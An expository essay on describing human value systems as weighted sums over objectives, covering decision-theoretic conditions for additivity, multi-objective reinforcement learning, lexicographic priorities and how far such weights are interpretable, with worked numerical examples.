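# Describing human value systems as weights over objectives, and how interpretable such descriptions are

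## What does it mean to describe a value system by weights?

A value system is a person's or group's ranking of options in light of several values, such as safety, fairness or comfort. One common way to represent such a ranking in a computer is as a list of weights, one number per value, that determine how much each value counts when it conflicts with the others. A program scores every option on every value, multiplies each score by the weight for that value, adds the products and picks the option with the largest total. Lung transplantation in the United States already uses this kind of arithmetic. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes how the allocation rule for lungs adds up weighted attributes of each patient into one score.

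The format interests AI researchers because anyone can look at the weights. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a learned function that scores its answers but usually has no names for its priorities. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Constitutions to Control* that the standard methods collapse many considerations into one overall human judgement, "obscuring what drives the resulting reward". A short list of named weights could be easier for people to read and change, but how much easier depends on several things that the list leaves out, beginning with what the names mean.

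### From a word to a number

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour. A program cannot compute with an abstract concept directly, so somebody has to supply a grounding, a rule that turns the facts about an option into a number for how far the option promotes the value.

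Their example comes from uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it. That definition did not suit a second community, which supports older people. They mostly ask for help without volunteering, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The two communities therefore needed different formulas for fairness. The first compares a person's requests with their offers, and the second measures how far the distribution of tasks is from an equal split.

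Once every value has its rule, each option has a vector of scores, one for each value. Depending on the problem, an option can be a route, a law or the outcome of a law, and the choice matters. Zilberstein and colleagues object to surveys that ask whether patient A should get a transplant before patient B, because the answers mix up the ends people care about with the means of reaching them. They instead ask people to compare outcomes of the whole transplant system, on measures such as deaths on the waiting list and equity, and use an optimisation program to search for the allocation rule.

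The weights come last. Write s₁(e), …, sₘ(e) for the scores of an option e on m values, and w₁, …, wₘ for the weights. The weighted sum, which the technical literature also calls linear scalarisation, is

U(e) = w₁s₁(e) + w₂s₂(e) + … + wₘsₘ(e), where every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ = 1.

A person with these weights prefers option e to option f exactly when U(e) is larger than U(f).

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 doesn't limit which rankings they can describe. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every total by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Weights of 2 and 1, for example, describe the same person as weights of 2/3 and 1/3. But under this convention each weight must be read as a share of a fixed total, so one weight can rise only if another falls, and a list of m weights contains only m − 1 free numbers.

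Banning negative weights limits which value systems can be described. Schwartz let people rate a value's importance from −1 to 7, with −1 for a value they oppose, and Osman and d'Inverno also allow negative importance, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does not allow negative weights. An agent in its model can be indifferent to a value, which then has weight zero, but cannot want less of it.

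### Two routes

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the model with a driver choosing between two routes. Route 1 is short but goes through the congested city centre, so the car burns a lot of fuel. Route 2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. The driver cares about efficiency and sustainability, which the researchers measure by travel time and fuel consumption. Both are costs, so the scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. Route 1 scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while Route 2 scores −2.1 and −1.2.

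Suppose that efficiency matters twice as much to the driver as sustainability. With weights of 2 and 1, route 1 (the city route) totals 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6, and route 2 (the highway) totals 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. The highway has the higher total, although efficiency has the larger weight and the city route is more efficient. This is because taking the highway loses 0.3 on efficiency, which doubles to 0.6, but gains 0.8 on sustainability. (The paper's sentence on this point swaps the routes by mistake; its formula has them right.)

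How heavy would efficiency have to be before the driver switched? Call its weight w, which leaves 1 − w for sustainability. The routes tie when the weighted loss equals the weighted gain:

0.3w = 0.8(1 − w), so 1.1w = 0.8, and w = 8/11, or about 0.73.

| Weight on efficiency | Weight on sustainability | Route 1 total | Route 2 total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.90 | −1.65 | Route 2 |
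| 2/3 | 1/3 | −1.87 | −1.80 | Route 2 |
| 8/11 | 3/11 | −1.85 | −1.85 | Tie |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.84 | −1.92 | Route 1 |

At the tie, the weights on efficiency and sustainability are in the ratio 8 to 3. This ratio is a trade-off rate, meaning that this driver would give up about 2.7 units of sustainability for one unit of efficiency. Below the tipping point, the exact weight doesn't affect the decision. Drivers with efficiency weights of 0.1 and 0.7 both take the highway, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from this choice alone. The tipping point of 0.73 is also specific to these two routes and these units, and it would change if the researchers measured travel time differently.

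### Choices that unfold over time

Much of the AI work concerns agents that act over many steps, as a driver does when making a series of turns. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. It usually also includes a single reward for each action in each state. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one reward per value instead, so every stretch of road has an efficiency reward and a sustainability reward. The trip's score on a value is the sum of that value's rewards over all its stretches.

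The weighted sum suits this setting because the order of operations does not matter. Adding up the stretches and then applying the weights yields the same total as weighting each stretch and then adding. The weights therefore turn the several rewards into one ordinary reward at every step:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a), for action a in state s.

Standard reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, then works without modification. It produces a policy, a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. This convenience is one of the main reasons the linear form is so common, and it has nothing to do with human psychology.

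Different weights may lead to different policies. The policies worth having lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which improving on one value means doing worse on another. If every weight is above zero, the best policy for those weights is always on the front, because any policy that did better on one value and no worse on the rest would have a larger weighted total.

As with the two routes, behaviour can change in jumps as the weights vary smoothly, because the front may have only a few points. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated firefighters with two values, professionalism (best practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). They tried fifty evenly spaced sets of weights, and five were enough to reach every point on the front that their algorithm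 found.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers used weighted sums to describe preferences before the method was applied in AI. Multi-attribute utility theory deals with choices between options that differ in several respects at once. Zilberstein and colleagues, citing Fishburn's 1970 work and a later book by Keeney and Raiffa, call linear utility (a weighted sum) the canonical representation for such preferences. They also give a mathematical reason to favor it. If all we know about people is that they never prefer less of a good thing to more, finding the best option for just two of them can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, whereas a weighted sum needs one number per objective.

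The argument that AI in particular needs several objectives goes back to Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for keeping AI beneficial and found that all of them require decisions that consider several, possibly conflicting, factors. They argued that maximising a single expected utility supports such decisions poorly, and that an AI system should use a vector of utilities instead. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this argument to reward signals and suggests that separate objectives may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain from one number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) makes the same case and also discusses the growing demand for systems that can explain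 themselves.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument supports keeping the scores separate, but adding them up with weights is a further decision that needs its own justification. They wanted to combine the vector with non-linear ways of selecting actions rather than a weighted sum.

### Why proponents call the result interpretable

Researchers usually justify describing value systems by weights on the grounds of clarity. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses only weighted sums "to keep value system functions simple and interpretable". In the later paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider combining the value scores with a neural network, which could capture more complex preferences, but object that this "would seriously harm the interpretability" of their solution.

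They partly mean that the weights are few and have names. One simulated environment in this line of work is a car with three values (achievement, safety and comfort), and three labelled weights are easy to grasp. Gaebler and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They score each answer on written criteria, use the weighted sum as the reward, and argue that this makes the choices behind a model "easier to inspect, justify, and modify". But the list can grow too long to grasp at a glance, even though each criterion has a name and a definition. Gaebler and colleagues derived 329 criteria from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and used 89 of them in their experiments.

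Weights also let a reader compare two people, provided their weights multiply the same value scores. The reader can then see who cares more about safety and by how much. If both uHelp communities gave fairness a weight of 0.8, they would still want different rules because they score fairness differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the paper on societies, therefore treat a shared grounding as necessary for interpreting and comparing value systems.

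The most interesting claim about this format is that it separates disagreements about how much a value matters from disagreements about what it means. The weights record the first kind and the grounding records the second, so people who disagree about fairness can at least find out which kind of disagreement they are having. In practice, researchers in this tradition mostly assume a near-consensus on what each value means. They cite medicine as a field that has one, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

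The separation also shifts the difficulty of interpretation to the functions that score each value. In the firefighter and car experiments, each value score comes from its own neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units. A reader can see that safety has a weight of, say, 0.6, but the function that determines what counts as safe is as opaque as the reward models that the weights are meant to improve on. Gaebler and colleagues' criteria are easier to interpret because each has a written definition, but a language model applies those definitions and may do so differently than the reader would.

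### Three tests

A weighted description can be interpretable in one sense but not another. "Interpretable" can mean that people can read the weights, that the weights drive the decisions, or that changing the weights has the expected effect, so it helps to check each one separately.

Weights are readable if they give a reader a correct idea of what the system prefers. Short lists and plain names help, but the two routes show that these are not enough. Someone who knew only that efficiency counts double would probably guess the city centre. To predict the choice, a reader also needs to know roughly how far the options differ on each value. Comparing people's weights can mislead in a similar way. In some runs, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found two sets of weights that expressed different preferences but led to the same policy, so a reader would see a disagreement that made no difference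 to what the agents did.

Weights describe a decision faithfully if they are what drove it. A navigation program that computes the two totals and takes the larger one meets this standard by construction. People may not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuitions drive moral judgement more than deliberate calculation does. They hypothesize only that a weighted model can reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough for artificial agents. Language models fall somewhere in between. Gaebler and colleagues used the weighted sum to select the best of several candidate answers, then trained the model to imitate the selected ones. The weights fully determine which answers the model learns from, but the finished model does not use them when it replies.

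Weights are correctable if changing one has the effect that its name leads people to expect. If an agent actually maximises the weighted sum, raising one weight while keeping the others in the same proportion to each other will never make it choose an option that scores lower on that value. This guarantee is weak because the chosen option may not score any higher. For example, raising the driver's efficiency weight from 0.67 to 0.72 does not change the route, but raising it from 0.72 to 0.74 does.

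With a trained system even the weak guarantee can fail, because training may not find the policy that scores best under the new weights. Gaebler and colleagues got the shifts they wanted when they changed the weights on political argumentation and on fulfilling requests in three language models. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much less success in training language models to generate process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. The experiments put extra weight on particular aspects of quality. With Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, the extra weight failed to improve the aspect it was applied to, and a reward without it did better on every aspect. A Qwen model responded to the weights in part.

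## When do someone's preferences fit a weighted sum?

All three tests require that some set of weights reproduces the person's preferences. AI researchers usually assume that such weights exist. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make this assumption and call the result welfarist utilitarian, meaning that it treats each value as a separate source of good. Decision theorists have worked out what a person's preferences must be like for a weighted sum to fit them. The conditions depend on whether the person knows how each option will turn out, and they are stricter than one might expect given how popular the format is.

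### When outcomes are certain

Suppose first that there is no uncertainty. A person's ranking of options generally has to be complete and transitive for a numerical score to reproduce it. Complete means that the person can compare any two options, so someone who refuses to compare certain options doesn't fit the model. Transitive means that if they like a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then they like a at least as much as c.

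A person's preferences can be written as a sum of separate contributions from each value only if they also satisfy mutual preferential independence. This means that when options differ only within some group of values, the person ranks them the same way whatever the fixed levels of the other values. In the simulated car, the values are achievement, safety and comfort. A passenger who would give up some comfort for a safer ride on a slow trip must accept the same trade on a fast one.

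If at least three values matter to the person, and their preferences meet this condition, then there are functions v₁, …, vₘ such that the person prefers option e to option f exactly when

v₁(e₁) + … + vₘ(eₘ) > v₁(f₁) + … + vₘ(fₘ),

where eᵢ is the level that option e reaches on value i. (There are also technical conditions, roughly that levels vary finely enough for a change in one value to offset a change in another.) Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, trace the result to Keeney and Raiffa's textbook and to Gerard Debreu, whose *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* first appeared in 1960. It also works in reverse, since preferences that fit such a sum always satisfy independence. The functions are unique except for the choice of zero points and a common unit.

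Two values are a harder case than three because, with only two, independence requires little more than a fixed direction of preference on each. This matters for the driver who cares only about efficiency and sustainability. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* covers this case by adding the Thomsen condition, a rule about chains of trade-offs. Suppose that a rise from x to y on the first value offsets a drop from b to a on the second, and that a rise from y to z offsets a drop from c to b. Then a rise from x to z must offset a drop from c to a.

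However, the theorem yields a sum of curves vᵢ, while a weighted sum multiplies each score by a constant wᵢ. The two match only if the grounding has already transformed each score so that vᵢ equals wᵢ times the score, plus a constant. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a person who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. Let the scores be the numbers of garments, with weight t for trousers and j for jackets. The first preference requires 3t > 3j. The second requires 3t + 3j > 6t, so j > t, and no weights satisfy both. But if a fourth pair of trousers is worth less to this person than a first, a sum can still fit both choices, using a trouser score that rises more slowly as the number of pairs increases.

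Analysts can get the curves wrong if they use the obvious method of asking about one value at a time, such as what quality of life lies halfway between poor and perfect. Smith and Dyer illustrate this with an imaginary person who values a life by multiplying its quality (from 0.2 to 1), the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. These preferences satisfy mutual independence, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive score exists. But when an analyst asks for the midpoint of the quality range, this person will naturally answer 0.6. The correct midpoint for the additive score is about 0.45, because its curve for quality is a logarithm.

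An error like this can reverse choices. With consumption fixed, the person prefers 25 years at quality 0.4 (0.4 × 5 = 2.0) to 9 years at quality 0.6 (0.6 × 3 = 1.8). They also prefer 25 years at quality 0.6 (0.6 × 5 = 3.0) to 49 years at quality 0.4 (0.4 × 7 = 2.8). The one-at-a-time questions would produce one score for a life's quality and another for the square root of its length. On these scores, the lower-quality life is 0.2 worse on quality and 2 better on length in both comparisons. Any weights that favour it in the first comparison also favour it in the second, so no weights fit both of the person's choices.

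This person's preferences violate difference independence, which requires an improvement on one value to feel equally large whatever the levels of the others, because better health is worth more to them in a longer life. Some theorists distrust questions about how large an improvement feels, since no actual choice corresponds to the answer. Smith and Dyer consider asking instead how much money people would pay for each improvement, but the usual way of adding up those payments requires the same assumption. They also find that analysts routinely score values separately, often without mentioning the assumption. In one 134-attribute model for the US Air Force, project teams agreed on the shape of each attribute's scoring curve, and the analysts then added the weighted scores.

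Some work on AI value systems also fixes the grounding, meaning the scores for how well each option meets each objective, before fitting the weights. The weights can then misdescribe a person with consistent preferences if the scores don't reflect how much that person values different levels of each objective.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Most real decisions are gambles, since a driver rarely knows what the traffic will do. The main result here comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved it in 1955 for groups of people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for the objectives of an artificial agent. There are two premises:

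- The ranking of gambles by each objective, and the overall ranking, all obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are the standard conditions under which someone ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- If two gambles are equally good by every objective, they are equally good overall.

It follows that the overall utility is a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities, plus a constant.

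A small example makes it clear where the linearity comes from. Score outcomes 0 or 1 on safety and on comfort, in that order. One gamble is a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another is a coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both offer an even chance of safety and an even chance of comfort, so they are equally good by each value alone, and the second premise makes them equally good overall. Expected utility then requires

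U(1, 0) + U(0, 1) = U(1, 1) + U(0, 0),

which leaves no room for a bonus for getting both values or a penalty for getting neither. Someone who would rather be sure of one than risk having neither is not being irrational in any obvious way. They just reject the second premise, and the weighted sum goes with it.

Pitis's version allows negative weights. He chose the weaker premise so that a group could count a sociopath's wishes against an option. Ruling out negative weights requires also assuming that the overall ranking never goes against what every objective favours. Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone whose preferences go into the sum assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, and it fails when they disagree.

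When outcomes are uncertain, the shape of the scores must also reflect attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it, while a cautious person may not. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the reward chooses the certain 5, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is only about 1.66. But when reward arrives over several steps, the square root of the total is generally not the sum of the square roots of the steps. Skalse and Abate prove that in general no step-by-step reward can reproduce a nonlinear transformation of the total.

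Harsanyi's theorem has a proven counterpart for agents that act over time. Suppose someone ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards. A single reward per step can reproduce that ranking over all policies only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also reproduces it. So a person's preferences can be given to a standard learning algorithm as one number per step only if those preferences are linear in this sense.

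Even then, the objectives must all be discounted at the same rate. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by a tenth with each day of delay. The total value is 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow, which is the best plan. But the agent faces the same choice the next day, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. Pitis proves that if objectives can have different discount rates, no overall ranking can both satisfy Harsanyi's premises and guarantee that the plan ranked best today will still be ranked best tomorrow.

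### Preferences that break the conditions

Some preferences meet these conditions once the scores are rescaled, and others fail them on any scale. Values that matter much more in combination can be of either kind. In the quality-of-life example, each value raises the worth of the other, and taking logarithms restores a sum. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a meal, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The better wine depends on the main course, so no separate scores for wine and food can add up to the right ranking. Rescaling also fails for two values that are worthless without each other, because improving one matters only when the other is present.

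When someone's preferences don't fit a weighted sum, many decision analysts would blame the list of values. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a diner who prefers steak tomorrow after pizza today, and pizza tomorrow after steak today. The diner's preference for tomorrow's meal depends on today's, which violates the independence that a weighted sum requires. But the diner evidently cares about variety, and the sum works again if the analyst adds variety to the list as a separate value. This makes the list longer, and the new value is awkward because nobody can change the variety of two meals without changing one of the meals.

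A minimum standard is harder to fit with a weighted sum. Someone might require a safety score of at least 5 and, once that is met, care only about comfort. Offered (4, 10) or (5, 0), where safety is listed first, they take (5, 0), so a weighted sum must give safety more than ten times the weight of comfort. Offered (6, 1) or (9, 0), they take (6, 1), so comfort must have more than three times the weight of safety. No positive weights meet both conditions. Independence fails too, because comfort matters only once safety reaches 5.

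Whether a preference for balance fits a sum depends on how strict it is. Someone who prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 0) and (0, 10) may find that each value matters less the more of it they have, and a sum of square roots can fit that preference. No sum fits a person who judges every option by its lowest score, a rule called maximin. If comfort is at zero, no gain in safety or achievement matters to this person, but the same gain may matter a great deal when comfort is high.

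Skalse and Abate examine maximin, minimum standards, strict priority and a rule that counts how many thresholds a policy meets. Except in degenerate cases (such as a standard that every policy already meets), a single step-by-step reward cannot reproduce any of these rules' rankings of policies. Skalse and Abate illustrate the maximin result with an agent that can repeatedly choose between one unit of the first reward and one unit of the second. To keep the lower total as high as possible, the agent should favour whichever reward it has collected less of, so it has to remember its past, which an agent with an ordinary reward never needs to do.

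### Kagan's additive fallacy

Moral philosophers have argued about a similar assumption. Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy" concerns the moral status of acts, not preferences, and its target is a common method of argument. To find out whether some factor matters morally, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it, philosophers compare two cases that are alike in every other respect. If the cases differ morally, they conclude that the factor matters in general. If not, they conclude that it has no importance of its own. Kagan's objection goes roughly like this:

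1. A single pair of cases supports a general conclusion only if the factor makes the same difference in every setting.
2. The reason to expect this is a picture in which an act's moral status is a sum, and each factor adds or subtracts its own amount whatever else is true.
3. Some factors do not behave that way. Killing a bystander seems much worse than failing to save one. But in self-defence, pushing an attacker into a pit seems no worse than letting the attacker fall in.
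4. So moral status is not in general a sum, and one pair of cases cannot settle how much a factor matters elsewhere.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, and a defender of sums can say that this step describes the factor badly. Perhaps what counts against an act is doing harm to someone who has not given up their protection by attacking, rather than doing harm as such. That factor is absent from the self-defence cases, so it can have a constant effect wherever it is present. This is the same move as adding variety to the list of meals, and sometimes it reveals what people care about. But the move is always available. If every exception is given a new factor, a sum can fit any set of judgements, and people can no longer learn much about harm from the weight on "doing harm".

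Another possible reply is that factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that the two forms are equivalent for choices without risk. But zero has no logarithm, and self-defence looks exactly like a case in which one factor multiplies another by zero. I think a limited form of Kagan's point still holds: a weight estimated from one kind of case may be wrong for another, even if it fits the first perfectly.

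### A policy that no weights select

A weighted sum can rank a good compromise below other options whatever the weights are. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two values. Switching from any one of them to another improves one score and lowers the other, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first value has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies total 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the extreme policies always totals at least 5 and beats the middle one.

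The policy at (4, 4) loses because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes, and a weighted sum can only find points on the convex part of the front, where it bulges outward. A policy scoring (6, 6) is also in the middle, but it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) describes a procedure that steps through a grid of weights and collects every policy that is best for some of them. This recovers only the convex part of the front, so a finer grid would still miss (4, 4).

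Nothing is lost if only averages matter. An agent can flip a fair coin at the start and follow one extreme policy or the other, which gives an average of (5, 5), better than (4, 4) on both values. A delivery company that makes thousands of trips might reasonably care only about averages. But each trip scores 10 on one value and 0 on the other, and a passenger who takes one trip, or a patient who has one operation, lives with that result. Someone who applies maximin to each outcome gives the coin flip 0 and the middle policy 4, while someone who applies it to the averages gives the coin flip 5. Both care about balance, and they disagree only about whether to average before or after applying maximin.

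The gap also depends on how the grounding scales the scores. Suppose each value matters to the person in proportion to the square root of its score, and every policy produces its scores with certainty. The three policies then score about (3.16, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3.16). With weights of one half each, the middle policy totals 2 and the other two total about 1.58, so the middle policy wins. It also beats the coin flip. A weighted sum therefore cannot select the compromise only for people whose value scores are linear.

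### Strict priorities as extreme weights

Some people rank their values in strict order, such as putting safety first and using comfort only to break ties. Decision theorists call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. A weighted sum can express this ordering if the scores come in whole steps and have limits, because safety can then be given enough weight that even the largest gain in comfort can't make up for losing one step of safety. Otherwise, a large enough gain in comfort could make up for some losses of safety.

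Suppose that comfort ranges over 100 steps and that one step of safety must outweigh all of them. With weight w on safety and 1 − w on comfort, this requires w > 100(1 − w), so w must be above 100/101, or about 0.990, which leaves less than 0.01 for comfort. This person may still care a lot about comfort, and they choose entirely by it whenever two options are equally safe, but a reader would probably take them to be almost indifferent to it. Adding values makes this worse. With three values of 100 steps each, weights in the ratio 10,201 to 101 to 1 are enough, and the last value gets about 0.0001.

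The trick works only if differences in safety have a minimum size. If safety can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, then under any fixed weight a large gain in comfort will outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Policies that choose at random allow such small differences even in a small environment, because probabilities vary continuously. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that no function of two expected scores, linear or not, can reproduce a strict priority for one score over the other across all such policies. Such a function would have to give every level of safety its own interval of the number line to hold the levels of comfort. There are uncountably many levels of safety, but the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals.

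Picking out the best policy is easier than ranking all of them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues turn an ordering of values into weights by combining multi-objective learning with linear programming, which finds the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Their earlier workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), gives a proof that suitable positive weights exist in any finite environment. With two values, another policy may gain on the lower value but lose on the higher one, compared with the best policy. The weight on the higher value only has to exceed the largest ratio of such a gain to the corresponding loss. For more values, the researchers combine the lower ones into a single reward and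 repeat the step.

Their algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some set of positive weights. It then picks the one that ranks first under the strict ordering. Finally, a linear programme looks for the smallest weights under which this policy beats all the others by some margin, with the weight on the agent's own goal fixed at 1. In a synthetic environment with seven values and about 820,000 states, the first stage took almost five hours and the other two together took about a hundredth of a second. If people change the ordering, only the two fast stages have to run again.

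Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement (reaching its destination). The intended policy avoids every pedestrian and every bump, and scores 6 on achievement. A car that pursued only achievement would score 10 but hit pedestrians and bumps. A basic learning algorithm found the intended policy using the computed weights, which were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, or about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.24 when rescaled to add up to 1. Safety ranks highest but has the smallest weight, so anyone who read the weights as importance would get the ranking backwards.

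This happens because the programme finds the smallest weights that make the intended policy score highest. The car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps, so the penalties only have to outweigh the time it saves by hitting them. Hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each carry a 10-point penalty before weighting, but these weights reduce the penalty to 5.5 for the pedestrian and 7.5 for the bump. If the car had to choose between them, it would get a higher total by hitting the pedestrian. The programme guarantees that the intended policy ranks first, but not that the other policies are ranked correctly. Skalse and Abate insist on reproducing the whole ranking because training in complex environments often stops short of the best policy.

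Another option is to drop the weights and keep the ordering. The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps all the policies that score within a set tolerance of the best on the first value, then narrows these down by the second value, and so on. "As comfortable as possible, while staying within 2 points of the safest policy" is easier to understand than a weight of 0.990, but the mathematics is harder. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Bellman equation, which lets standard algorithms build a good long-run plan from one-step decisions, does not apply to strict priorities. Earlier methods that tackled such tasks directly were heuristics without guarantees, and some failed even to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new algorithm, but claim only that the algorithm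 has the potential to solve these problems.

### Non-linear ways of combining value scores

If someone's preferences don't fit a weighted sum, another formula might fit them better. Three other formulas can each select the middle policy from the earlier example.

Multiplicative utility adds a term for having two values together. With scores from 0 to 1, an example is

U = 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂ + 0.6s₁s₂.

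Suppose the total value is 0.2s₁ + 0.2s₂ + 0.6s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ score two values from 0 to 1. Either value alone is worth at most 0.2, and both together are worth up to 1. A negative last term would describe values that can stand in for each other. Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979) gives conditions under which this form is correct. As Smith and Dyer explain, the levels of the other values may change how large an improvement feels, but not which of two improvements feels larger. This form is harder to interpret than a weighted sum because the first 0.2 no longer measures how much the first value matters. An extra unit of s₁ is worth 0.2 when s₂ is 0 and 0.8 when s₂ is 1.

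Soft maximin is a compromise between averaging the scores and looking only at the lowest. One version is

U = −(1/β) ln(w₁e^(−βs₁) + … + wₘe^(−βsₘ)).

When β is close to zero, soft maximin is nearly the weighted sum, and as β grows it approaches the lowest score. With equal weights and β = 0.05, the policy at (10, 0) gets 4.38, which is higher than the 4 that (4, 4) gets. With β = 0.1 it gets only 3.80, so (4, 4) ranks higher. Two people with identical weights can therefore choose differently because their β differs, and β has no everyday name. When outcomes are certain, soft maximin ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum of the curved scores −e^(−βsᵢ), but no weighted sum of curved scores reproduces the ranking of strict maximin.

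The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of values as well as to each value alone. With two values and a weight of 1 for the pair, it takes the lower score and adds the difference between the two scores, multiplied by the weight of the higher-scoring value. If each value alone has a weight of 0.3, then (10, 0) gets 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, while (4, 4) gets 4. When the individual weights add up to 1, the formula reduces to the weighted sum. The Choquet integral can describe some values in a list as complements and others as substitutes, but the number of weights roughly doubles with every value added.

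| Formula | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | Free numbers, 3 values | Free numbers, 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Multiplicative, scores divided by 10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 3 | 10 |
| Soft maximin, β = 1 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.69 | 3 | 10 |
| Choquet integral | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 1,022 |

Soft maximin and the Choquet integral also need all the scores to be on a common scale, since they depend on which score is lower. A weighted sum does not, because a change in units, such as measuring travel time in hours instead of minutes, can be offset by adjusting the weight. For agents that act over many steps, applying any of these nonlinear formulas to a trip's totals generally means that the agent no longer has a single reward for each step. The agent may then have to track how much of each value it has already collected, and anyone who wants to understand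 its next action has to know that history as well as the weights.

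## What does the size of a weight tell a reader?

A weight alone doesn't show how much a value matters to someone, because adjusting the weights can offset any change of units. Suppose the driver who weighted efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability measured efficiency as minus the travel time in tens of minutes, and sustainability as minus the fuel burned in litres. The city route then takes 18 minutes and burns 2.0 litres, while the highway takes 21 minutes and burns 1.2 litres.

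Suppose the researchers now record time in minutes. Every efficiency score becomes ten times as large, so its weight must be divided by ten to keep the same preferences. The weights of 2/3 and 1/3 become 2/30 and 1/3, or 1/6 and 5/6 after rescaling to add up to 1. The city route now totals (−18 − 5 × 2.0)/6 = −4.67 and the highway totals (−21 − 5 × 1.2)/6 = −4.50, so the driver still takes the highway, and every other choice stays the same too. But a reader who took the weights as priorities would think the driver put efficiency first before the change and sustainability first after it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who devised the example, warn that such formulas "must be interpreted with care" because the results depend on the units.

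In general, if an analyst multiplies each score sᵢ by a positive number cᵢ, the weights that preserve the ranking are

wᵢ′ = (wᵢ/cᵢ) / (w₁/c₁ + … + wₘ/cₘ).

The analyst can turn any list of positive weights into any other by choosing the cᵢ. If each cᵢ is proportional to wᵢ, all the weights become equal, and the person's choices stay the same.

The exchange that the person would accept stays fixed. This driver treats ten minutes as worth two litres, or five minutes per litre. The highway takes three minutes longer but saves 0.8 litres, which is worth four minutes to the driver. This comparison explains the choice better than either list of weights does.

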